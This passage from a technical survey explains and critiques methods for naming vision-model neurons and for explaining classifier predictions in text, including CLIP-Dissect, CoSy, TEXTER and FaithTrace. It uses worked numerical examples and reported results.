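The two models meet only in the last step, so a great deal depends on the matching function. Oikarinen and Weng's choice is soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI). It first turns each row of the matrix into probabilities over the words, $p(t_m\mid x_i)$, in the same way as CLIP chooses among captions but with a scale factor of 10. Next it ranks the images by how strongly they activate the neuron and gives each a weight $w_{ik}$, the assumed chance that image $i$ is a true example of what neuron $k$ detects. The weight is 0.998 for the top image, falls steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the rest. The fit between neuron and word is

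$$F_k(t_m)=\prod_i\Big[1-w_{ik}\big(1-p(t_m\mid x_i)\big)\Big]$$

An image with zero weight contributes a factor of 1 and drops out, while an image with a weight near 1 contributes roughly CLIP's probability for the word. The final score compares this fit with the average fit over all the neurons $C$ in the layer:

$$\text{score}_k(t_m)=\log F_k(t_m)-\lambda\log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}F_j(t_m)\Big),\qquad \lambda=1$$

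The second term penalises words that would suit most of the layer.

Suppose there are five images, three words and a layer of three neurons. The numbers below are invented. Only the top two images count for each neuron, with weights of 0.998 and 0.97.

| Image | "bird" | "yellow" | "street" | Activation of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| Goldfinch | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 7.4 |
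| Yellow taxi | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Sparrow | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Crow | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The other two neurons respond most to the crow and the sparrow, and to the taxi and the sparrow. The scores for the neuron in the table are then:

| Word | Fit to this neuron | Average fit in the layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | 0.337 | 0.402 | −0.2 |
| "yellow" | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.9 |
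| "street" | 0.00048 | 0.0144 | −3.4 |

"Bird" fits the neuron's images best, but it fits the crow-and-sparrow neuron even better, so the method chooses "yellow". That name is too broad. The neuron seems to detect yellow birds, since the yellow taxi barely activates it. The taxi has zero weight, so it doesn't count against "yellow", and the method couldn't choose "yellow bird" anyway because it isn't in the list.

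### The test on output neurons

ResNet-50 has 1,000 output neurons, one for each ImageNet class. With the 1,000 class names as the concept set and ImageNet's validation images as probing images, CLIP-Dissect gave 95.0% of these neurons exactly the right name. Random guessing would get 0.1%. The result depends heavily on both the matching function and the probing images:

| Matching function | ImageNet images | Broden images | CIFAR-100 images |
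|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Comparison of rank order | 89.8% | 57.5% | 36.3% |
| WPMI, with a fixed set of top images | 87.0% | 47.1% | 23.8% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 70.5% | 46.2% |

CLIP-Dissect correctly named 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons and 22 of 59 bird neurons using images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, none of them dogs or birds. It identified a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP and the classifier apparently agree about which of these pictures look most like a heron. A correct name can therefore rest on images that don't show the thing named, and a person who checked the name against the top images would reject it.

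With 20,000 common English words as the concept set, exact matches are too strict a test, since many class names aren't in the list. Oikarinen and Weng instead measured how close the chosen word was in meaning to the class name. They used two text encoders for this, CLIP's own and mpnet, which has no connection to CLIP:

| Method | Similarity by CLIP | Similarity by mpnet |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.69 | 0.30 |
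| MILAN, a captioning model trained on human descriptions of neurons | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect, ImageNet class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The CLIP column is circular because CLIP both names the neurons and scores the names. If CLIP places "zebra" and "stripes" close together, it's more likely to confuse them when it names a neuron, and then more likely to give the wrong name a high score. The mpnet column avoids this problem, and CLIP-Dissect's lead is larger there, so the circularity didn't create the lead.

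The comparison still favours CLIP-Dissect because Network Dissection could only choose from the concepts in Broden, which lacks ImageNet's class names. A fairer test used a scene classifier and only the 267 output neurons whose names appear in Broden. Both methods had the same images and words. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the neurons correctly and Network Dissection 44%, even though Network Dissection also had the human labels.

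### Why hidden neurons are harder to name

CLIP-Dissect assumes that the right word is in the concept set, that CLIP ranks the probing images correctly for that word, and that one word can describe the neuron. All three are nearly guaranteed in the test with ImageNet class names, because Oikarinen and Weng put the right names in the concept set, CLIP is good at matching ImageNet photographs to them, and training ties each output neuron to a single class. Hidden neurons have no such tie to a single nameable thing. The researchers also picked the matching function that did best on output neurons, so the 95% probably slightly overstates how well the method works even on those neurons.

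CLIP-Dissect made several clear errors in the early layers of ResNet-152. It labeled a neuron that probably detects blue "underwater", a mistake human annotators also made. It labeled a neuron for stripes "zebra", and it missed a neuron that simply responded to white backgrounds. The method averages each activation map into one number, which discards where in the image the neuron responded. CLIP then compares the word with the whole image, so it can't separate the stripes from the zebra.

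The names also describe only a neuron's strongest responses. For the most interpretable neurons, the names fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% had only a slight connection to the name. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that this may simply be because the probing set contains too few images of each concept.

Some evidence suggests that the names of neurons in late hidden layers carry real information. Oikarinen and Weng took the neuron in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer that contributed most to each prediction, and guessed the predicted class from that neuron's name alone. They were right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's names, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Because this test uses the target model's own weights, it is more relevant to faithfulness than inspecting the top images. But the similarity measure used for guessing relied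 partly on CLIP's text encoder, so the test isn't entirely independent of CLIP.

### A comparison on ADE20K

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, got much less encouraging results from a hidden layer near the output. They trained a ResNet50V2 to recognise ten types of scene, such as kitchens and streets, using photographs from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have labelled the objects in each scene. They then used three methods to name the layer's 64 neurons.

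Dalal and colleagues' own method, Concept Induction, uses symbolic logic. For each neuron, it collects the images that produce at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation and those that produce at most 20%. It then searches a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia categories for a category, or a combination of them, that covers the objects in the strongly activating images and excludes the others. For the second method, they gave GPT-4 the object labels of both groups and asked what distinguished them. CLIP-Dissect used only the images and the list of 20,000 words.

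CLIP-Dissect produced 22 distinct names for the 64 neurons. It named eight neurons "bedroom", seven "restaurants", and one "mississauga", after the Canadian city. CLIP may have favoured scene names because the photographs it was given showed whole scenes.

To test a neuron's name, Dalal and colleagues searched for it on Google and downloaded the resulting images. They considered the name confirmed if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron. With another set of images, they tested whether the neuron responded more strongly to images found with its own name than to images found with the other names.

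| Method | Neurons with a confirmed name | Distinct confirmed names | Neurons that passed the further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |

GPT-4 and Concept Induction had a large advantage because they could use human object labels. The confirmation rule is also lenient because it ignores how often a neuron responds to other images, so almost any name would pass for a neuron that responds to almost everything. One neuron that Concept Induction named "central reservation" responded to 96% of the matching images and 85% of the rest. Dalal and colleagues say a response had to reach 80% of the neuron's maximum, but they sometimes report a median activation of zero when about half the images count as responses, so it seems that any activation above zero was enough.

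CLIP-Dissect's failures are serious, though. One of the neurons it labeled "bedroom" responded to 2% of bedroom images and 46% of the others. Dalal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect each concept from all 64 activations together. These did as well on CLIP-Dissect's words as on Concept Induction's, with about 92% accuracy. The layer as a whole could therefore distinguish bedrooms, but CLIP-Dissect attached the word to individual neurons that didn't.

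### Discarding weak names

One response to bad names is to keep only those with a high matching score. Oikarinen and Weng suggested a fixed cutoff of 0.16, based on their own ratings of the names, and 78% of ResNet-50's neurons passed it. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, point out that the score depends on the words and the probing images, so a fixed cutoff may not suit a new setting. They used each layer's average score as the cutoff instead.

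They applied this to four vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. About 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer passed. In the first layer, the most common names were colours, with "green" appearing 19 times in one model. In later layers, most names were for objects and living things. The number of distinct names roughly doubled from the early layers to the late ones.

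A cutoff at the average score discards more than half of these names whether the layer's names are good or bad, so it can't show that a layer is impossible to name. The score also comes from CLIP, so a name that CLIP is confidently wrong about can easily pass the cutoff. But the finding about colours is probably right, because CLIP-Dissect's known errors are in the opposite direction, with "stripes" misnamed as "zebra" and "blue" as "underwater".

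### Methods that followed CLIP-Dissect

FALCON (Kalibhat et al., 2023) tries to avoid naming a neuron after things that merely appear alongside the right concept. It crops the images that strongly activate the neuron to the relevant region and uses CLIP to find matching captions in a large collection from the web. It then looks for words that these captions share and removes those that also fit images to which the neuron barely responds. For example, if the neuron barely responded to pictures of zebras without visible stripes, FALCON would remove "zebra". FALCON also names groups of neurons, because its developers found that most neurons had no clear meaning on their own.

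SemanticLens, published by Dreyer and co-workers in 2025, doesn't commit to a word at the start. It runs each neuron's top images through a model such as CLIP and stores the average embedding:

$$v_k=\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{x\in B_k} I_x$$

$B_k$ is the set of top images for neuron $k$. A user can type "watermark" and get the neurons whose vectors are closest to that text, or compare the vectors of two models. This makes it practical to search a large network for something worrying. However, the average relies on CLIP to capture what the images have in common, and it mixes the responses of a neuron that detects two unrelated things.

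MAIA (2024), by Shaham and co-workers, is an agent built on a multimodal language model. It tests its guesses about a neuron by choosing, generating or editing images and reading the neuron's activation. For the "zebra" neuron, it could paint the stripes out of a photograph and check whether the activation falls. Shaham and co-workers tested MAIA partly on artificial neurons built to detect chosen concepts. This allows tests on known concepts other than class names, although artificial neurons presumably respond more cleanly than real ones.

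*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five of which are the best matches for the neuron. Given the scores so far, a language model proposes a new concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept based on the top three. One neuron initially labelled "pool table" responded more strongly to "weightlifting". On average, 25% of LINE's results were concepts outside the standard word lists.

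None of this helps much if the neuron has several unrelated meanings. A sparse autoencoder tries to replace neurons with units that are easier to name. It is a small network that takes a layer's activations $a$, converts them into a longer list of features $h$, and reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$h=\max(0,\,W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d h+b_d$$

Training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\gamma\lVert h\rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most features to zero for any given image. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the autoencoder may learn a separate feature for each.

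To name a feature, researchers can show a multimodal language model the images that activate it most and ask what they have in common. Zhang and co-workers did this in 2024 for features inside LLaVA, using a larger model of the same family to write the names. The name can be a full phrase instead of an entry from a word list. But the language model bases the name only on what the images share, and it may pick a property that has no effect on the feature. The reconstruction is also never perfect, so even a correctly named feature may leave out part of what the target model computes.

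### Generating images from the name

Hidden neurons have no answer key, but a good name should at least predict what activates the neuron. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turn this into an automatic test. They give the name to an image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, run the pictures through the target model, and compare the neuron's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. With $A_1$ for the activations on the generated images and $A_0$ for those on the controls, they compute two scores:

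$$\text{AUC}=\frac{\#\{(a,b)\in A_0\times A_1: a<b\}}{|A_0|\,|A_1|},\qquad \text{MAD}=\frac{\bar A_1-\bar A_0}{\text{sd}(A_0)}$$

AUC is the chance that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does, so 0.5 is no better than random. MAD, the mean activation difference, measures how far apart the average activations for generated and control images are, in standard deviations of the control activations.

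Kopf and colleagues first checked the scores on output neurons. With the true class names, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for all four models tested, while random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then turned to hidden neurons in the second-to-last layers:

| Target model | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 (scenes) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
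| Vision transformer ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DINO, a transformer trained without labels | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

INVERT needs labelled images and picks the name with the highest AUC on them, so this test suits it. FALCON did little better than chance on a ResNet-18. Every method tended to score lower in earlier layers, perhaps because the names there are worse or because the generator can't draw them. MILAN often produced names such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and a poor picture of white areas is weak evidence about whether the name was right.

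In Zaigrajew and colleagues' later comparison, CLIP-Dissect's AUC was 0.87 on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and 0.76 on DINOv3, a newer model in the DINO series. LINE scored 0.97 and 0.94. But LINE chooses names by generating pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and checking which ones activate the neuron. This is very nearly what CoSy measures, so LINE's high scores are unsurprising.

Using an image generator doesn't fully remove the circularity of judging CLIP with CLIP either. Such generators often contain a text encoder like CLIP's, as Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. Kopf and colleagues also used CLIP to check that the generated pictures resembled real ones. CoSy is still far less circular than comparing two words with CLIP, because the neuron's activation comes from the target model. But it could still give a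 high score to the wrong name "zebra" for a neuron that responds to stripes, because the stripes on a generated zebra would activate the neuron.

### Sanity checks for the scores

This weakness affects many scores besides CoSy's. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examined 18 ways of scoring a name and found that most fail to penalise names that are too narrow or too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to exactly the four yellow birds in a set of ten images. Two are goldfinches and two are canaries. The other six images show four birds of other colours and two cars.

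| Name | Active images that the name fits (recall) | Images fitting the name that are active (precision) | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goldfinch" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "yellow bird" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "bird" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Suppose a neuron detects yellow birds. Raters who look only at its most activating images measure recall, so they would rate "bird" as highly as "yellow bird". A test that generates pictures from the name is closer to measuring precision, and it would score "goldfinch" as highly as "yellow bird". The F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is highest for the right name.

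Oikarinen and colleagues used two checks to test methods for scoring how well a name fits a neuron. The missing labels test removes the correct concept's label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random other images until it is twice as common, which imitates a name that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A scoring method passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both on real networks and in simulations with ideal neurons.

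Only five methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve. In the missing labels test on real networks, MAD fell for 60% of neurons and CoSy's version of AUC fell for 53%. In the extra labels test, recall didn't fall for any neuron. The results for WPMI, the basis of CLIP-Dissect's matching function, were inconclusive because they depended on the settings. Two of the three researchers who ran these tests created CLIP-Dissect and had earlier relied on ratings of top images, so they had little reason to want these results.

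They also tested which scores best separate right names from wrong ones for neurons whose meaning is known. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), WPMI (0.80), CoSy's version of AUC (0.76) and MAD (0.70). Cosine similarity got only 15.9% of names right as CLIP-Dissect's matching function, probably because CLIP-Dissect applied it to CLIP's raw similarities, which are all positive and differ little between images. The newer tests instead used labels or estimated probabilities, which are near zero for most images.

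The newest methods look weaker when judged by correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues correlated each neuron's activations with the name's similarity to each image, as scored by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the average correlation was about 0.08 for LINE and 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect. On both scene classifiers, LINE had a higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect but a lower correlation. Describe-and-Dissect is an older method that has a language model summarise captions of the images that activate a neuron most. SigLIP's errors may explain some of the low correlations, but the names evidently predict very little of how a neuron responds across ordinary images.

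The choice of score matters most for rare concepts. In Oikarinen and colleagues' simulations, every score except recall passed the extra labels test for neurons that were active on more than 10% of images. Several failed as activations became rarer, because a few wrong labels barely change a score that also counts thousands of images that neither activate the neuron nor fit the name. Sparse autoencoders produce rare activations by design, so a bad name for one of their features is especially likely to pass if the score is unsuitable.

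## Explaining predictions in text, tested by intervening on the classifier's features

Several methods use a phrase, or a short list of phrases, to explain why a classifier labeled a particular photograph "goldfinch". A neuron's name doesn't explain this. The methods compare candidate phrases with the features that the classifier computes for the photograph just before its final layer. Most classifiers learn these features without any text, so a researcher first has to map them into CLIP's embedding space.

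### Text-to-Concept

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, did this with an aligner that only multiplies the features by a matrix and adds a constant. They ran ImageNet photographs through both models. With $f(x)$ for the target model's features and $I_x$ for CLIP's image embedding, they chose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ that minimise the average squared error:

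$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert Wf(x_i)+b-I_{x_i}\big\rVert^2$$

This needs no labels, and a random fifth of ImageNet's training images was roughly enough in their tests. A user can then compare any phrase $t$ with the photograph as the target model represents it:

$$s(x,t)=\cos\big(Wf(x)+b,\;T_t\big)$$

Moayeri and colleagues kept the aligner simple so that it would change the content of the features as little as possible. A large network might learn to compute concepts that the target model lacks.

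The translation was tested by using the aligned models as zero-shot classifiers. On a task with 17 broad categories, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. On digits, most models barely beat random guessing, probably because recognising digits is of little use on ImageNet. Most models beat CLIP at recognising colours, but that test had only 11 images, each a plain square of a different colour.

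Colours were predicted much less accurately in photographs. RIVAL10 is a set of ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with human labels for 28 attributes. Similarity scores from an aligned ResNet-50 predicted these attributes with an AUC of 0.8. The scores were most accurate for object parts and least accurate for colours.

Moayeri and colleagues also trained a linear layer to predict the ten classes from the 28 scores. This concept bottleneck model was 93.8% accurate, close to the 94.5% of a linear classifier that used the human labels. It mistook one truck, photographed against a lot of sky, for a ship, mainly because of the concept "blue". This is a useful explanation of the new linear layer, but ResNet-50's original final layer doesn't use these scores, so it may make different mistakes for different reasons.

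### What the alignment error hides

Moayeri and colleagues measured the aligner's fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in one model's features that the aligner can predict from the other's. $R^2$ was above 0.6 for many pairs of models, but it is an average, so it doesn't show which concepts are in the variation that the aligner fails to predict.

For comparison, they trained a second kind of aligner to match ImageNet photographs directly to their class names. It was about 5% more accurate than the original on tasks related to ImageNet, but 11% less accurate on unrelated ones such as textures and shapes. An aligner can therefore do very well on classes while losing much of the other information.

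The error also doesn't reflect any features that don't help predict CLIP's embedding. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and this version of CLIP has 512 dimensions, so the features can change in at least 1,536 independent directions without affecting the aligned embedding. The classifier may rely on some of these directions, which no phrase can describe.

Low error can be misleading, because the aligner will use any correlation that reduces it. If most goldfinches in the training photographs sit on thistles, the aligner can predict CLIP's response to thistles from a feature that detects only goldfinches. "Thistle" would then get a high score even though the classifier has no thistle feature.

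### A phrase can match without mattering

Even a perfect aligner would leave the harder problem of finding which features a prediction depends on. Suppose a classifier has only two features, one for thistles and one for yellow, which already correspond to two directions in CLIP's space. A goldfinch photograph has the features $z=(3,4)$, and the classifier's score for "goldfinch" is $g(z)=2z_1$, so it depends only on the thistle feature. The gradient of the score is $(2,0)$.

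| Phrase | Direction | Cosine similarity to the features | Change in the score per unit step in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow belly" | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| "thistle" | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 2 |

Text-to-Concept would choose "yellow belly" because it has the higher similarity. But the classifier would give a grey bird on the same thistle the same score, because the features contain the information that the bird is yellow but the final layer doesn't use it.

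This happens with real classifiers too. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a cat photographed among cushions, where Text-to-Concept explained the prediction "cat" with the word "cushions". The paper proposes a method called TEXTER to deal with this problem.

### TEXTER

TEXTER first finds the features that contributed most to the prediction and translates only those:

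1. It estimates each feature's contribution with Integrated Gradients, which moves the features in small steps from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient of the class score along the way. With $M$ steps, the contribution of feature $j$ is

$$a_j=z_j\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial g_c}{\partial z_j}\Big(\frac{m}{M}z\Big)$$

2. It takes the six features with the largest contributions and generates a "concept image", an artificial picture optimised to activate them strongly.
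3. It runs the concept image through the target model and the aligner, and picks the phrases that are most similar to the result.

In the two-feature example, the thistle feature contributes $3\times2=6$ and the yellow feature contributes $4\times0=0$, so TEXTER would generate a picture of thistles. For the cat, it produced "whisker spots".

The phrases come from a list of 130 for each prediction. GPT-3.5 writes 100 from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, writes 30 after seeing the photograph and the predicted class. In most of the tests, TEXTER works on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the original neurons. This helped greatly with transformers. A standard vision transformer gave the concept image the same label as the photograph in 99% of cases with the autoencoder, compared with only 11% with the original neurons. But for a ResNet-50 trained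 with DINO, the autoencoder lowered the figure from 79% to 48%. When the label changes, it is doubtful that the concept image shows what decided the original prediction.

The main test of the phrases has a serious flaw. Yamauchi and colleagues measured how well each method's phrases matched the concept images, and TEXTER chooses its phrases by matching them to those same images. They also reported the comparison with the original photographs, which Text-to-Concept won, as one would expect. These are the results for ResNet-50:

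| Test | Random phrases from the list | Text-to-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to TEXTER's concept images | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| CLIP similarity to the original photographs | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

The last two rows are more informative because they use the target model's own scores. A model called CLIPSeg marked the image region that matched each phrase, and the researchers then inserted or deleted that region. TEXTER did best on all five target models, though on ResNet-50 its lead was small and Text-to-Concept did slightly worse than random phrases.

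Like other tests that hide regions, this one can't separate "cat body" from "striped pattern". Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that textual explanations still lack good tests of faithfulness. CLIPSeg can also mark the wrong region, and the test then scores a phrase using unrelated pixels.

### FaithTrace

The same three researchers then tried measuring a phrase's effect on the class score directly. Their method, FaithTrace, appears in Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. It uses the same aligner and the same kind of phrase list, but it turns each phrase into a direction in the target model's feature space. This is the direction in which a small change to the features raises their similarity to the phrase fastest. With $h=Wz+b$ for the aligned features, and hats for vectors scaled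 to length 1, it is

$$v_t=\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}=\frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\,W^{\top}\big(\hat T_t-s\,\hat h\big)$$

The phrase's score is the directional derivative of the class score, which is the rate at which the class score rises as the features move in this direction:

$$\text{influence}(t)=\nabla g_c(z)\cdot\frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

In the two-feature example, the scaled direction is (0.8, −0.6) for "thistle" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "yellow belly". The influence scores are therefore 1.6 and −1.6. FaithTrace ranks the phrases correctly, but it gives "yellow belly" a negative score even though yellow has no effect on this classifier. This happens because cosine similarity depends on the proportions of the features, so the quickest way to make them more similar to "yellow belly" includes reducing the thistle feature, which lowers the class score.

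Yamauchi and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the influence score of each method's first choice for two of the five target models.

| Method | ResNet-50, mean score | ResNet-50, negative scores | DINO transformer, mean score | DINO transformer, negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases from the list | −0.041 | 86% | −0.027 | 79% |
| Text-to-Concept | 0.014 | 39% | 0.003 | 49% |
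| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25% | −0.008 | 63% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 4% | 0.047 | 4% |

FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest influence score on the list, so no method choosing from the same list can beat it on that score. The other rows are still useful because they show that increasing the similarity to Text-to-Concept's chosen phrase lowered the class score for 39% of photographs on ResNet-50 and about half on the DINO transformer. The figures for random phrases are strange, because the language models had written those phrases to fit the class. The classifiers may ignore most of what people associate with a class, or the effect of cosine similarity in the "yellow belly" example may push many scores below zero.

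A second test moved the features by larger amounts, from 1% to 32% of their length, towards or away from each phrase, and measured the change in a confidence score based on the gap between the predicted class and the next-highest-scoring class. This test uses the same directions, so it also favours FaithTrace. The effects on ResNet-50 were still small. Moving away from FaithTrace's top three phrases lowered the confidence by an average of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for TEXTER and under 0.2 for random phrases.

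On the DINO transformer, the drop was 6.6 points for FaithTrace and about 2.2 for both TEXTER and random phrases. With random phrases, this model's confidence also fell when the features moved *towards* the phrase. Any sizeable change to the features seems to lower the model's confidence, much as a grey patch in an image does. The drop for random phrases is therefore the right baseline, and TEXTER didn't improve on it here, although it did better than random phrases on the same type of model in the CLIPSeg test.

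Another weakness of FaithTrace is that a phrase can score well without being true of the photograph. The influence score measures how the class score would change if the features moved towards the phrase, whether or not the photograph shows what the phrase describes. Many classifiers, including ResNet-50, have a linear final layer, so the gradient of a class score with respect to the features is the same for every photograph. The ranking of GPT-3.5's 100 phrases therefore probably changes little from one goldfinch photograph to the next, and may reflect what the classifier associates with goldfinches in general more than what it found in this one. One way to account for the photograph would be to multiply each phrase's effect by how strongly the concept is present, as Integrated Gradients does for single features.

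Some of the examples are still convincing. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, Text-to-Concept explained the error with "bird in motion", while FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show them in wetlands, so the background may well have caused the error. Yamauchi and colleagues didn't replace the background to see whether the classifier would recognise the jay.

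### Minimal sets of concepts

FaithTrace scores one phrase at a time, so it can't show that a prediction depends on two concepts together. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, remove whole sets of concepts from the features and check whether the predicted class changes. They look for two kinds of set:

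- An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction when the method removes all the others.
- A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction when all the others stay.

Suppose a classifier still predicts "goldfinch" when the only concepts left to it are the thistle, or the yellow body and black wings together. The abductive explanations are {thistle} and {yellow body, black wings}. The contrastive ones are {thistle, yellow body} and {thistle, black wings}, because changing the prediction requires removing the thistle and at least one of the other two concepts. Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set, and one of the search algorithms uses this to find both kinds together.

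To remove a concept, the method maps the target model's features into CLIP's space, changes the embedding there, maps it back with a second linear map, and runs the target model's final layer on the result. Canizales and colleagues compare three ways of changing the embedding. Their own makes it orthogonal to the removed concepts while keeping its projections on the others. Let $e$ be the embedding and $C$ a matrix with one column for each concept vector. Let $q$ list the target values, which are 0 for a removed concept and the original inner product for any other. The new embedding is then

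$$e'=e-C\,(C^{\top}C)^{+}\,(C^{\top}e-q)$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse. With a single concept vector $c$ of length 1, this reduces to $e'=e-(c\cdot e)\,c$, which subtracts the part of the embedding that points along $c$.

Checking a set properly would require trying every combination of the remaining concepts, which is impossible with 300 of them. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring a concept never switches the classifier from its original prediction to another, so they can check each set with one run of the final layer. They report evidence for this assumption, but exceptions are easy to imagine. For example, restoring "red crest" might well change the prediction from "goldfinch" to "cardinal".

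They applied the method to CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19 (an older convolutional network), using the RIVAL10 photographs and a collection of satellite images. They explained groups of images, such as all the correctly classified cars or all the lakes mistaken for pasture. In the four groups they discuss in most detail, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image with at least one of the removal methods.

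It is not surprising that a few explanations apply to a large share of the group, because each image has so many. The most thorough search found an average of about 550 abductive and 1,600 contrastive explanations per car image. The most frequent explanations were also fairly stable when the researchers split a group in half, but this doesn't rule out a systematic error in the linear maps, which would appear in both halves.

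Some of the explanations are bizarre. For CLIP's correct classification of satellite images as "annual crop", the five most widely applicable explanations included {fairy} and {coal}. For ships, they included {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}. CLIP was the target model in both cases, so a poor map between two models can't be the cause. The removal step is a more likely cause, because removing more than a hundred concepts leaves an embedding unlike that of any real image, and "fairy" may happen to align slightly with the right class.

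VGG19 had the lowest share of plausible explanations, according to Gemini 3 Pro, which judged whether each concept was relevant to the class. Canizales and colleagues warn that this may be due to the linear maps rather than how VGG19 classifies images. As a safeguard, the method only uses images whose label stays the same when their features are mapped to CLIP's space and back with every concept kept. But the label can stay the same even if the maps lose some of the evidence behind it, and the method can't attribute a prediction to the lost evidence.

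### Rationales from a language model

A multimodal language model can write a fluent paragraph about a photograph without any aligner. VALE, which Natarajan and Nambiar (2024), in *VALE*, describe, combines such a model with two other tools:

1. SHAP, a tool that estimates Shapley values, finds the point in the image that contributed most to the prediction.
2. SAM takes this point as a prompt and returns the object there.
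3. LLaVA receives the cut-out object and a question that contains the predicted label, such as "Explain the object in the image: 'bald_eagle'?"

LLaVA described a bald eagle in flight, with a white head, brown body and extended talons. The classifier influences this text only through the label and the location of one point. If the classifier had relied on the talons instead of the head, SAM would probably have returned the same bird, and LLaVA would have written the same description.

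Choosing settings for SHAP raises a related problem. With 100 or 200 evaluations of the classifier, the highest-scoring point led to segments that included background, and with 300 or more it fell on the object. Natarajan and Nambiar took this as a sign that the higher settings were right. More evaluations do make the estimate more accurate, but a point on the background isn't necessarily an error, since some classifiers rely on the background.

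They scored the descriptions with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences a text shares with a reference written by a person. For the bald eagle, LLaVA's score depended on which label the question contained:

| Label in the question | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 0.163 |
| "bird" | 0.129 |
| "eagle" | 0.263 |
| "bald_eagle" | 0.267 |

Natarajan and Nambiar correctly conclude that the classifier's prediction directly influences the language model, but a label typed in by hand would have had the same effect. The scores also come from only one image and one reference, so small differences between them mean little.

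Given sonar images of the seabed, LLaVA described a sunken aeroplane as apparently made of wood. A longer question that mentioned sonar raised the BLEU score for a picture of a ship from 0.057 to 0.270. However, LLaVA's answer and the human reference both contain the words "windows and portholes aligned along the sides, indicative of a yacht design". Such a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the reference probably wasn't independent of the model's output.

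Comparing explanations with reference texts would measure only their plausibility, even if the references were careful and independent. The reference for the eagle mentions the white head and suggests that the bird may be looking for prey. Someone could write that without knowing anything about the classifier. Two classifiers that recognise eagles by completely different features would get the same reference.

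TEXTER and FaithTrace also give a multimodal language model the photograph and the predicted class, but use it only to propose candidate phrases. The classifier's features then determine which phrases the user sees, so two classifiers that give the same label for different reasons can get different explanations.

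## Finding a classifier's failures with CLIP and image generators, tested on planted biases

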